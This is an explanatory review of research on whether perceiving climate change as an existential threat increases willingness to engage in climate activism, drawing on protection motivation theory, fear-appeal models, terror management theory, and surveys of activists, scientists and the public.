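# Perceived existential risk from climate change and willingness to engage in climate activism

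## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many people who campaign on climate change believe that it threatens human survival. Social psychologists have tried to find out whether that belief makes people more willing to protest. A student invited to sit down in the road outside a coal plant, for example, may think that the world could become unliveable if people keep burning coal. The student may also expect the police to come, perhaps with pepper spray, and worry that a criminal record could make it harder to get a job after graduating. Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren (2024), in *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, call the danger of leaving climate change unchecked the risk of inaction, and the danger an activist runs by protesting the risk of action. Their four German studies compare the two.

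The student can avoid the risk of action completely by staying at home. Turning up would do little or nothing about the risk of inaction, because one more person in the road makes no visible difference to the climate. So someone can believe that humanity is in mortal danger and still see no reason to turn up on Saturday. To find out whether people who hold this belief go anyway, researchers have to ask and observe them.

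Psychologists use "perceived existential risk" to mean how likely or how serious a person judges an existential outcome of climate change to be, as recorded by survey questions. The first problem with this term is the word "existential".

### Existential risk and existential threat

The strict meaning of "existential risk" comes from philosophy. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined it as a risk where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom's examples of disasters that fall short are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has a shorter definition, "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation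 or a permanent dystopia would destroy that potential, but Ord does not count "new dark ages". By this standard, warming that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be among the worst events in history but would not be an existential catastrophe.

Hardly anyone outside philosophy uses the term this strictly. In speeches and surveys, "existential threat" covers anything from severe harm to the end of civilisation. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that loose vocabulary hinders the study of worst cases. They also criticise the philosophers' definition as "deeply ambiguous" because it depends on what one takes human potential to be. They define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply, within years or decades. They treat extinction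 risk separately and admit that the 25% threshold is partly arbitrary, but it makes clear that a catastrophe can be very severe and still fall far short of extinction. "Existential risk" is best kept for the strict sense and "existential threat" for the loose one.

### How the survival claim entered climate politics

Officials were already calling climate change an existential threat, in the loose sense, when the new protest movements took up the phrase. On 10 September 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a speech that "we face a direct existential threat" (UNFCCC, *UN Secretary-General Antonio Guterres Calls for Climate Leadership*). Seven weeks later, a new British group, Extinction Rebellion, blocked the road in front of Parliament.

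Extinction Rebellion's *How XR started* identifies the catalyst for the group's founding as a report that year from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The group's language went much further than the UN's. Before the launch, Extinction Rebellion's *Rebellion against UK Government’s criminal inaction on climate breakdown* described traffic disruption as a minor inconvenience "when compared to the potential extinction we are facing". On the day of the launch, 31 October 2018, Extinction Rebellion's *Over 1000 people block Parliament Sq to launch mass civil disobedience campaign* described "societal collapse and mass death as inevitable, with human extinction a real possibility" unless governments acted fast. In the same statement, Gail Bradbrook, one of the group's members, accepted that the campaign might end in arrests and prison: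 "We are ready for that." The statement therefore includes both of the student's dangers and treats climate change as the greater. Police arrested 15 people that day, according to Common Dreams (2018).

The word "extinction" in the group's name is ambiguous. Within a few paragraphs, the launch statement uses it for both the loss of wild animals and the possible loss of human beings. A year later, Extinction Rebellion (2019) said it aimed to "halt mass extinction and minimize the risk of social collapse", where "mass extinction" most naturally means the loss of other species. Someone who agrees that climate change will cause extinctions may be thinking only of other species. Some survey questions on existential risk are ambiguous in the same way.

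The school strikes began in August 2018, when Greta Thunberg, then 15, sat down outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to class. The strikers' own collection, *Greta Thunberg speeches*, includes an address she gave in Katowice, Poland, on 3 December 2018, during that year's UN climate conference, in which she spoke of "an existential threat". At Davos the next month she told business and political leaders to panic and said, "Either we choose to go on as a civilization or we don't". That sentence is about the end of civilisation, which the human species could survive. In a talk in Stockholm she had complained that everyone already called climate change an existential threat and then carried on as before, so her demand that people act on the phrase was newer than the phrase itself. She didn't set a date for the end. In July 2019 she told the French National Assembly that the world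 would not end in 11 years, but that by about 2030 it might pass tipping points that nobody could reverse.

In *Imagined Climate Futures and Collective Action*, Santos, Rebelo and colleagues (2025) describe the 2019 strikes as a turn from hopeful visions of a better society to pictures of collapse. They call a picture apocalyptic if the catastrophe lies ahead and people can still cut emissions in time to prevent it. In a post-apocalyptic picture, the catastrophe has already begun or can no longer be avoided, and attention moves to adapting and living with loss. Two people can therefore both give the top score for danger on a questionnaire when only one of them thinks there is much left to prevent.

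### Whether climate change could end humanity

Estimates of existential risk in the strict sense are small. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change within the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported. This figure is an informed judgement, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. About four years after *The Precipice* came out, Ord argued in *The Precipice Revisited* that the risk had fallen. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, and the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity (roughly the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air) from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, which makes extreme warming less likely.

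Kemp and colleagues use the same narrowed range but are more worried. They point to an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C, and to the lack of research on how warming might set off wars or food crises that make each other worse. They call societal collapse or even extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that catastrophic scenarios deserve study but already get plenty of attention from scientists and the public, in places too much. In a later review, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) treat the question as still open, while noting that both Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill judge the direct risk of extinction to be very low. Much of the disagreement is about indirect risks, such as war and food crises.

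When Jim Skea became chair of the IPCC in 2023, he told *Der Spiegel* that warming beyond 1.5 °C would not end the world, DW reported. According to The Wire's summary, he added that such warming would make the world more dangerous but would not be an existential threat to humanity.

Someone who believes climate change is likely to cause human extinction holds a view that these researchers do not share, including those who most want the worst cases studied. Calling climate change an existential threat may well be right, depending on what the person means by it. Whether these beliefs are correct does not settle how they affect behavior, because a mistaken belief can motivate people to protest as well as a true one can.

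### Activism, identity and efficacy

Climate activism means acting with or for a group to change climate policy or how companies behave. Eating less meat changes one's own consumption, so it falls outside this definition. The distinction is not always clear, though, and the first of the German surveys counted boycotts of meat and dairy as collective action.

Uysal and colleagues consulted student activists in Germany before settling on two lists of actions. The non-confrontational actions are joining an organisation, marching in a demonstration, taking part in a solidarity farm or an energy cooperative, and running educational events. The confrontational ones are occupying a site, blocking a factory, damaging property, and joining protests that demand real commitment, such as those at Hambach Forest and Lützerath, a wood and a hamlet that activists occupied to stop coal mines from expanding.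 The researchers count an action as confrontational, even without violence, if an opposing group such as the police is present or expected to intervene. This definition includes some expectation of police involvement, which could partly explain a survey finding that people willing to take confrontational action also expect trouble with the police.

Activist identity is how much people see themselves as climate activists and feel tied to others who are. Respondents rate statements such as "I identify myself as a climate activist" and "I feel a bond with climate activists." People may reject the label even after marching ten times, or feel the bond without ever having marched.

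Efficacy comes in two forms. Collective efficacy, sometimes called group efficacy, is the belief that people acting together can achieve the goal. Participative efficacy is the belief that one's own contribution makes a difference to the joint effort. The student with the invitation might be sure that five thousand people could shut the coal plant and equally sure that 4,999 could do it. That student would have high collective efficacy but almost no participative efficacy, and so a good reason not to take part.

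### How to read the studies

Suppose a researcher surveys 200 students, half of whom see themselves as activists. Each student says whether they think climate change threatens human survival and rates their willingness to join a blockade on a scale of 1 to 5. The average willingness in each group, using invented numbers, is as follows.

| | Sees a threat to survival | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Activists | 4.2 (80 students) | 3.9 (20 students) |
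| Non-activists | 2.2 (20 students) | 1.9 (80 students) |

Across all the rows, the 100 students who see a threat have an average willingness of 3.8, compared with 2.3 for the other 100. This tendency of alarm and willingness to go together is a correlation. Its size is a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. A correlation alone doesn't show what causes what. Alarm may bring students to protests, or speeches at protests may have alarmed them.

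Among activists, alarmed students are only 0.3 points more willing than the rest, and the difference is the same among non-activists. Most of the 1.5-point gap arose because activists are both more alarmed and more willing. Researchers use regression to make this kind of comparison for many characteristics at once. A regression coefficient is the difference in the outcome associated with a one-step difference in one characteristic, with the others held equal. Here it is 0.3. But researchers can adjust only for what they measured, and they can also adjust for too much. If alarm led some of these students to become activists, the 0.3 leaves out part of alarm's effect on willingness.

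A randomised experiment avoids both problems. The researcher tosses a coin to decide whether each student reads an article about the collapse of civilisation or one about railway timetables. This splits both activists and non-activists roughly evenly between the two groups. If the students who read about collapse are then clearly more willing to join a blockade, the article caused the difference. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

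Suppose instead that willingness is the same in both groups. Fear for human survival may have no effect, or the article may not have frightened anyone. So the researcher also includes a manipulation check, asking each student after the reading how likely civilisation is to collapse. If both groups average 4.4 out of 5, the article failed to change the belief, and the experiment has not tested the belief's effect. One of the German experiments failed its manipulation check on existential risk.

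Of the 200 students, 60 say they would join the blockade on Saturday morning, but only nine come. Psychologists call this the gap between intention and behaviour. It is a problem for most of the research, because asking people what they would be willing to do is much easier than observing a blockade. The gap may also differ between the two dangers. People can easily act on fear for the future of humanity in a questionnaire, whereas fear of arrest probably deters them most when the police are in sight. Surveys could therefore overstate the effect of the first fear and understate the effect of the second. At its launch, Extinction Rebellion announced that thousands of supporters online were pledging to be arrested in future, but pledges alone don't show how many would go through with it.

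Researchers and campaigners hold three views about how believing that climate change threatens human survival affects people's willingness to act. The first is that it makes them more willing, because the burdens of protest seem small next to so large a danger. The second is that it discourages them, because people who think everyone is doomed see little point in trying. The third is that the belief matters less than whether people see themselves as activists and think that acting together, and their own part in it, will make a difference.

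## The view that a sense of existential danger moves people to act

Campaigners such as Extinction Rebellion and Thunberg, who present climate change as an existential threat, generally expect the warning to move people to act. Some of the researchers who study climate protest share this view. Fabian Dablander, a lead author of a large survey of scientists, said in the University of Amsterdam's *Scientists and climate change* (2024) that climate change is "an existential threat to humanity" and that everyone should therefore ask, "how can I best contribute at this crucial moment in human history?" Adam Aron, a psychologist and co-author, hoped that news of scientists' worry would itself "wake people up".

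Stollberg and Jonas (2021) argue that people can experience the climate crisis as a threat to their need for control, for certainty and for their own existence, and that the resulting anxiety is "one of the strongest motivators" of both greener private habits and activism. This threat is "existential" in the sense that it concerns basic human needs, so a person could feel it without expecting humans to go extinct.

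The argument has three premises:

1. People act against dangers that they judge to be severe.
2. Extreme stakes justify a high personal cost, such as arrest, and people who see the stakes will pay it.
3. Telling people about the stakes makes the danger seem more severe to them without weakening their belief that action works.

If all three are true, telling people that climate change threatens human survival should make them more willing to protest, even at some risk to themselves. If only the last one is false, the belief could still motivate people who already hold it, but campaigners would gain little by spreading it.

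### Protection motivation theory

A well-developed theory supports the idea that people act against severe dangers. According to Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory*, the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed it in 1975, when studies of frightening health messages were giving contradictory results. Rogers argued that such a message can convey how bad an outcome would be, how likely it is, and how well a recommended response would prevent it, and that the audience judges each of these. A 1983 revision added people's confidence that they can carry out the response, the drawbacks of doing so, and what they gain by not responding.

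In the revised theory, a person makes two appraisals. The threat appraisal covers the risk of inaction. The student invited to sit down outside a coal plant considers how bad an unliveable climate would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (vulnerability), and weighs these against the rewards of carrying on as usual, such as a free Saturday. The coping appraisal includes the risk of action. The student considers whether blocking the plant would reduce the danger (response efficacy) and whether they could sit in a road for six hours (self-efficacy), and weighs these against the pepper spray and the criminal record (response costs). Together the appraisals produce "protection motivation", roughly an intention to act, which leads to behaviour.

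Rogers originally thought that people multiply these judgements. Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 1, the student rates the severity of climate change at 1, its likelihood at 0.9, and the chance that protest will help at 0. Multiplying the ratings gives zero motivation, however severe the danger, but adding them gives 1.9 out of a possible 3, so the student might still protest. The 1983 version let researchers test each judgement separately. Which version is right matters a good deal for climate change, because people who think that humanity is doomed often think that nothing will help.

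The best test of this among recent climate studies suggests that the effects of threat and efficacy roughly add together rather than multiply. *Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation* (2024) pools seven online studies of 3,761 American adults, who were asked how likely they were, in the next six months, to do things such as flying less or writing to an elected official. Politics, gender, ethnicity and belief in climate change accounted for 24.7% of the differences in these intentions. Adding threat and efficacy raised the figure to 45.6%, and letting the two multiply raised it only to 46.0%. The increase of about 21 points comes from threat and efficacy together, so it can't be credited to danger alone.

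Protection motivation theory began in health research, where perceived danger has a smaller role than beliefs about efficacy. Balla and Hagger (2024), in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*, describe two older meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) in which severity and vulnerability had small correlations with intentions and behaviour. Self-efficacy and response efficacy had larger correlations, and response costs had medium-sized negative ones. Health advice also has an advantage over a call to join a climate blockade, because a smoker who quits lowers their own risk of cancer.

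In the full theory, perceived severity and vulnerability motivate people by making them afraid. Someone who rates the threat "extremely severe" on a questionnaire but feels nothing would not be expected to do much. But frightened people can also make themselves feel better without reducing the danger, and Balla and Hagger list distraction, avoidance and denial among the ways they do this. Anger may be more useful to a protest movement. Stollberg and Jonas report that shared anger and guilt, and the feeling of "being moved", increase collective engagement. One plausible reason is that anger has a target, such as a government or a coal company, that people can confront by protesting.

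### Whether people who see more danger do more

In surveys, people who see more danger from climate change usually say they would do more about it, but often the action they have in mind is not activism. *Perceived Environmental Threats and Pro-Environmental Behaviors*, which uses a South Korean survey, starts from the premise that people who perceive more threat take more action, where "action" means accepting lower living standards and higher government spending on the environment.

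Perceived risk was most strongly linked to intention in a small European study, *Unpacking engagement in EU climate policies* (Arjomandi and Komendantova, 2026), which surveyed 161 people from Italy, Spain, Germany and Sweden online in the summer of 2023. It measured intention with two statements, "I would like to engage in climate policies" and "I would try to participate in climate policies". In its statistical model, perceived risk had a standardised coefficient of 0.686, compared with 0.284 for the perceived effectiveness of adaptation. This means that people one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) higher in perceived risk were about 0.69 standard deviations higher in intention, other things equal.

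The plain correlations with intention were nearly the same, 0.470 for risk and 0.442 for effectiveness. An ordinary regression on just these two beliefs, calculated from the published correlations, gives coefficients of about 0.41 and 0.37. Most of the apparent advantage of danger over efficacy therefore depends on the rest of the model, which corrects for noise in people's answers and includes social norms and environmental awareness. With only 161 respondents, two-thirds of them holding postgraduate degrees, the gap is weak evidence that danger matters more. The policies in question also concern adapting to a warmer climate, and a person could support flood defences without wanting to close a coal plant.

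A much larger British survey measured policy support separately from willingness to act, which is closer to activism. In *Motivational factors predicting pro-environmental policy support and behavioural engagement*, Valentini and Hanel (2025) surveyed 1,951 adults in May and June 2023. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much inaction on climate and nature would harm themselves, their families, future generations and others, and scored their support for about a dozen policies from 0 to 100. They also chose which of five actions they were willing to take that day, and on average they chose one. The actions included signing a Friends of the Earth petition and joining a local Extinction Rebellion group.

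Each extra point of perceived harm was associated with 3.69 more points of policy support, holding emotions, values, politics and other characteristics constant. For the number of actions, the coefficient was 0.03 and not statistically significant (p = 0.389). Negative emotions about climate change predicted both policy support and the number of actions. The table converts the coefficients to the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each characteristic.

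| One standard deviation more of | Policy support (0–100) | Actions picked (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived harm | +4.8 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Negative emotions | +4.3 | +0.35 |
| Belief that saving energy helps | +3.4 | +0.12 |

A sense of danger may affect people's activism as well as their voting. Before any adjustment, perceived harm had a correlation of 0.38 with the number of actions, which is respectable for a survey of this kind. It also had a correlation of 0.69 with negative emotions, so holding emotions equal may have removed part of danger's own effect, as protection motivation theory would predict. Valentini and Hanel did not test for this, though they did find that emotions partly link people's values and politics to what they do. They also averaged seven feelings, from sadness to disgust, into one score, so their results cannot separate fear from anger.

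Neither survey asked about human survival. Valentini and Hanel call the climate emergency an existential threat, but a respondent could give the top score for harm to future generations while expecting those generations to exist. The surveys are evidence about perceived severity, and they do not show whether believing that civilisation will end has any further effect on willingness to act.

Many scientists are both well informed about climate change and alarmed by it. Dablander and colleagues emailed more than 250,000 academics and received just over 9,000 replies from 115 countries, according to Phys.org's *Scientists and climate change* (2024). Of those who replied, 83% were worried about climate change "quite a bit" or "a great deal". The University of Amsterdam reported that 29% had engaged in climate advocacy, 23% had joined a legal protest and 10% had taken part in civil disobedience.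 The researchers acknowledged that scientists already involved in climate issues may have been more likely to answer. With a response rate of around 4%, the true shares could be much lower.

Even taken at face value, these figures limit how much worry can explain. If every scientist who had joined a legal protest was worried, then at least 60 in every 100 respondents were worried but had not joined one. For civil disobedience, the figure is at least 73. *Going Beyond Research*, by Dablander, Sachisthal and colleagues, gives worry a modest role. It describes low worry as one of several barriers that can stop scientists from being willing to act, along with doubts about whether action works and a lack of identification with activists. Willing scientists then need time, an opportunity and some acquaintance with a group, so on this account worry is closer to a precondition for activism than to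 its driving cause.

*Actions speak louder than words* notes that climate researchers reported about twice as many civic actions as other scientists in the same survey. Presumably they know more about the danger, but they also have more colleagues who campaign and more reason to think the public will listen to them. The comparison can't show which of these explains the difference.

Each of these surveys questioned people only once, so the link may exist because activism increases perceived danger. People who have risked arrest, for example, have a motive to believe that the cause was worth it. Political views can also influence both perceived danger and activism. In the British data, left-leaning respondents perceived more harm and picked more actions. Valentini and Hanel adjusted for political leaning but still say that their design supports no causal conclusion.

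### Whether extreme stakes outweigh personal cost

The claim about personal sacrifice is hard to dismiss as moral reasoning. If one extra protester had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, the protester would save eight lives in expectation, and a night in a police cell seems a small sacrifice for that. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning works for any chance that is not absurdly small.

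This argument works only for someone who values other people's lives. For a purely self-interested student, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving their own life isn't worth the bus fare. Such a student would see human extinction as no worse than being the only person to die in a heatwave. Extinction is worse because everyone else is lost too, including people not yet born, so the argument relies on a sense of duty as well as on fear.

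Later versions of protection motivation theory include a sense of duty. Newcastle University describes a 2020 version by Oakley and colleagues in which people who see a threat first ask whether dealing with it is their responsibility, and only then whether they can cope. Chen's version, from the same year, adds moral obligation. It accounted for about 74% of the differences in people's intentions to help limit climate change, more than the original theory did. That figure is probably inflated, because feeling obliged to act is close to intending to act.

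It is less clear whether people actually accept the personal risks of activism. George Mason University's *Who is willing to participate in non-violent civil disobedience for the climate?* draws on a nationally representative American survey. As the mobilising view predicts, the "Alarmed", the group most convinced of and worried about global warming, were more likely than others to support civil disobedience or be willing to join it. But more people supported organisations that break the law for the climate than were willing to do so themselves, and the researchers think fear of arrest is a likely reason.

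Many more scientists say they are willing to take part in climate activism than have done so. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* reports that 45% were willing to engage in civil disobedience and 10% had done so, while 58% were willing to engage in advocacy and 29% had done so. That is about one participant for every two willing scientists in advocacy, but only one for every four or five in civil disobedience. The difference could be due to the greater personal risk of civil disobedience, including arrest, or to a lack of invitations, since petitions are more common than blockades at most universities.

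### Whether people can hear the worst and still believe that action works

The claim about telling people the stakes has some indirect support, because people who are more alarmed tend to have more faith in action, not less. In Valentini and Hanel's survey, people who perceived more harm were more likely to believe that saving energy would reduce climate change, with a correlation of 0.55. Arjomandi and Komendantova found a much weaker positive correlation, 0.168. *Evidence for motivated control* reports two studies, one across several countries and one in Germany, in which people more distressed about climate change had more confidence in both their own and collective efforts, and took more climate action. The researchers propose that distress makes people want to regain control, and that believing they can make a difference is a way to do so.

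These comparisons between people are poor evidence of how a campaign would change the people it reaches. A veteran campaigner may be both frightened and confident, but a frightening leaflet could make someone who has never been to a meeting feel more endangered and less confident. In the seven American studies, messages meant to raise the sense of threat did so only slightly, and mainly among people who denied human-caused climate change. The messages did not reliably change what people intended to do. People who already accept the science may have little room to become more alarmed.

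Researchers sympathetic to the view that danger mobilises people tend not to recommend appealing to danger alone. Valentini and Hanel suggest that campaigns stressing harm to families and future generations could increase support, but they also recommend showing people community projects that have succeeded. The second recommendation would be unnecessary if people became confident that such projects can work without seeing examples.

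Young people interviewed for *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people* disagreed about whether fear or hope is better at moving people to act. Some of those with depression symptoms thought fear would work better, because a hopeful message suggests that things are already improving and people can relax. Some of those without such symptoms preferred hope. One of them said, "I'm trying really hard, but all I see is the bad stuff," and then asked what the point was of continuing to try.

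## The view that a sense of existential danger discourages people

Telling people how large the danger is may also remind them how little they can do about it. A smoker who learns that cigarettes are deadlier than they thought can still quit, but a student who learns that climate change could end civilisation also learns that the cause is the world's energy system and that other people make most of the decisions about it. The larger the problem looks, the more pointless an afternoon protest outside a coal plant may seem. Campaigners need people to hear how bad the danger is and still believe that action works. On this view, it is hard for people to do both, and hardest when they are told that humanity may not survive.

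People also have easier ways of dealing with fear than protest, such as ignoring the threat, which takes no time and carries no risk of arrest. Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), by researchers who worked on a 63-country trial of climate messages, makes the point with a joke that if we are all doomed, I may as well "buy a Hummer, and lie on my couch on election day". *I have no future*, a comment article, defines doomism as the belief that it is too late to address climate change and that apocalyptic breakdown is inevitable, and argues that the resulting despair "undermines action".

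### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The best-developed theory behind this view is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte introduced in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), partly to explain why frightening messages fail. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied it to environmental hazards. The model uses the same judgements of threat and efficacy as protection motivation theory, but it has much more to say about frightened people who don't act. It works in steps:

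1. A person hears a warning and judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there. Witte's example is radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials urged some 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but the public barely responded, because people did not feel at risk.
2. If the threat seems serious, the person becomes afraid and asks whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.
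3. If they think so, they try to control the danger. They think about the threat and change their plans and behaviour to reduce it.
4. If they think not, they try to control the fear. They avoid the subject, play the threat down, or decide that the messenger is manipulating them.

The perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and their sense of efficacy determines whether they try to reduce the danger or manage their feelings about it. Witte uses the term "critical point" for when perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy.

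Suppose two students, Lena and Tomas, get the same leaflet. It warns that civilisation could collapse within their lifetimes unless coal plants close, and invites them to a blockade on Saturday. Before reading it, both would have rated the threat at 3 out of 10. Now both rate it at 8. Lena helped to win a local campaign last year and puts her efficacy at 9. Tomas has signed petitions for years without seeing any result, and puts his at 5. (All of these numbers are invented.)

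For Lena, efficacy still exceeds threat, so the leaflet makes her keener and she signs up. Before Tomas read the leaflet, the threat was 3 and his efficacy 5. He had not reached the critical point, and he might have come along if a friend had asked. The leaflet raises the threat to 8, which exceeds his efficacy, so he throws it away and mutes the climate news. A milder leaflet might have made him a little more willing to take part. So might an equally frightening one that described protesters closing a plant and gave him a job to do on the day.

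If half the town responds like Lena and half like Tomas, a researcher who compares average willingness before and after the leaflet may find no change, even though the leaflet affected everyone who read it.

The model has serious problems. Threat and efficacy have no common scale, so it is hard to predict the point at which threat will outweigh efficacy. When a warning fails, a researcher can always say afterwards that it did. Climate research also gives the model little support. If warnings motivated people when efficacy was high and demotivated them when it was low, including an interaction between threat and efficacy should greatly improve predictions of people's intentions. In the seven pooled American studies of protection motivation, it added almost nothing. Those samples may have included few people who were both terrified and hopeless, but that would suggest such people are uncommon.

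Fear that discourages other responses may still lead people to protest. Witte discusses people who live next to a nuclear reactor, feel gravely threatened and see nothing they can do to protect themselves. They may deny that an accident could happen, ignore the reactor or react "through angry protests". In the model, such protest is a way of controlling fear, as denial is. That classification makes sense for a health agency that wants people to follow its advice, but the organisers of a climate movement often want angry protest. Evidence that frightened people reject official advice, or stop trying to shrink their own carbon footprints, is therefore weak evidence that they will stay away from a blockade.

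### Disbelief

Frightened people who do nothing about climate change may have stopped believing the warning, turned to defending their own group and the existing order, or concluded that it is too late. Those who think it is too late already accept the science completely, so more evidence of danger will not persuade them to act.

The best-known experiments on this view concern disbelief, but by 2009 researchers already doubted that frightening people was effective. That year, *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reported one study of climate images and one of climate "icons", things that represent climate change in people's minds. Frightening representations caught people's attention but were generally poor at engaging them personally. Engagement here means a personal connection with the issue, which need not involve politics.

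Two years later, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed in *Apocalypse Soon?* a reason why dire warnings might produce disbelief. Many people want to think that the world is just, orderly and stable. A catastrophe that harms children, who did nothing to cause it, contradicts that belief, and people can hold on to the belief by doubting the catastrophe.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire* describes the first of two experiments, in which students read a news article about global warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions. Those who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming.

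Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, which had 45 participants. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", to strengthen their belief in a just world, while the others unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. Everyone then watched two campaign videos, one of which showed a train speeding towards a small girl. Scepticism was 29% higher in the group primed to believe in justice, and willingness to reduce their carbon footprint was 21% lower.

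These results support a narrower claim than "doom backfires", which people often cite them to prove. Everyone in the second experiment saw the same frightening videos, so the 29% comes from comparing people who had read different sentences, not frightened people with calm ones. In the first experiment, the two articles differed in whether the problem looked solvable. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, summarise the original finding in those terms. Among people with a strong belief in a just world, dire messages with a solution reduced scepticism and dire messages without one increased it. Neither happened among people whose belief was weak. A campaigner could reasonably conclude that frightening articles need a hopeful ending.

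The experiments were also very small, with about 22 people in each half. At that size, an experiment has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which would be a huge effect for unscrambling a few sentences. Small experiments that reach statistical significance also tend to exaggerate the effect. Willer and colleagues, who include both of the original researchers, called the 2011 studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 participants in total. They also noted that public opinion on climate change had shifted since 2011. The original percentages are weak evidence by themselves.

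Even if the effect is real, it may not matter much for protest. Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund, the charity that made the videos, told Kaplan that strong messages can still activate people who already agree. Gaby was defending the charity's own work, but protest movements recruit mostly from people who accept the science. Someone who responds to a video by doubting global warming was probably unlikely to join a protest anyway.

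### Hostility and support for the existing order

According to terror management theory, people control their anxiety about death by holding on to a shared view of the world and trying to live up to its standards. This gives them "symbolic immortality", the sense of belonging to something that will outlast them. When something reminds them of death, they defend that view and become less tolerant of people who challenge it. A climate warning could therefore make people hostile to foreigners or protesters without making them more concerned about coal. Later experiments on threat, anger and authoritarian attitudes are relevant to this possibility.

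According to this theory, human extinction should be especially disturbing. People who die can expect their country, their children or their work to carry on, but none of these would survive the end of humanity. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) reports five studies of how people react to predictions of human extinction. In the first two, people who were sure that they had an immortal soul resisted an article forecasting humanity's end less than people who were not. In the other three, thinking about symbolic immortality made people who believed in a soul more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity will end. So what people accept about extinction seems to depend partly on what they would lose by accepting it. But resisting such predictions is very different from refusing to join a protest.

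System justification theory, which Jost and Banaji proposed in 1994, holds that people are motivated to see their social system as fair, legitimate or even inevitable, sometimes against their own interests. This motivation is stronger when they feel threatened, because a stable system makes them feel safe. The surge in support for many national leaders early in the COVID-19 pandemic fits this pattern. According to the theory, climate activists are asking frightened people to help change the system when they are most attached to it.

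Kim's (2024) master's thesis, *Does System Justification Mediate the Relations between Epistemic, Relational and Existential Needs*, partly supports this view, but its overall result goes against it. The thesis used a November 2018 survey of 1,000 Americans to measure "existential needs", meaning how far people avoid reminders of death and see the world as dangerous. People with stronger existential needs were more inclined to justify the system, and people who justified the system were less pro-environmental, as the theory predicts. Overall, though, people with stronger existential needs were more pro-environmental, because other influences outweighed the effect of system justification.

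Kim notes that Hennes and colleagues had found the opposite overall pattern in 2012, when stronger existential needs were associated with support for the status quo on climate. The two results don't settle much about activism, because a general tendency to see the world as dangerous is different from a belief that climate change threatens human survival, and people can be pro-environmental without being activists.

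Terror management researchers also disagree about which way threat pushes people. According to Kim, Greenberg and Jonas argued in a 2003 paper that threatened people hold more rigidly to whatever ideology they already have. If so, fear may lead a conservative to defend the coal industry and make an activist more determined. The theory would then predict a wider gap between the two, but no general loss of willingness to protest.

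### How common fatalism is

Fatalism is the simplest explanation for inaction because it doesn't assume an unconscious defence against fear. Someone who believes that nothing can prevent the worst can calmly make the reasonable decision to skip a protest.

Early in 2026, Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) asked 23,704 adults in 31 countries about the statement "Climate change is beyond our control – it's too late to do anything about it". On average, 25% agreed and 48% disagreed. More people agreed than disagreed in India (62% to 21%) and Japan (33% to 24%). In Germany, 18% agreed and 53% disagreed.

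Other surveys suggest that committed fatalists are even rarer. Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* reported that only 11–12% of 1,431 Canadians surveyed in late summer 2025 thought that climate action no longer matters. In December 2025, YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* put the American figure at 9%.

| Survey | Place | What respondents accepted | Share |
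|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | United States | Beyond our control, too late to do anything | 21% |
| YouGov | United States | Too late to avoid the worst effects | 9% |
| Ipsos | Canada | Beyond our control, too late to do anything | 17% |
| Ross | Canada | Climate action no longer matters | 11–12% |

Fewer Americans agreed that it is too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change than that it is too late to do anything about it, although the first claim should be easier to accept. The likely reason is the format of the questions. Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement, and some people will agree with almost anything. YouGov asked people to choose the closest of several views, including one that the worst is avoidable with drastic change. Many people who would otherwise agree with a pessimistic statement seem to prefer that option.

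If about one American in ten thinks it is too late, fatalism can't explain why most of the other nine have never been to a climate protest. It could still matter a good deal within the movement if people who follow climate news closely are the most likely to give up. Ross found that up to 37% of Canadians who use the social network Bluesky called themselves doomers.

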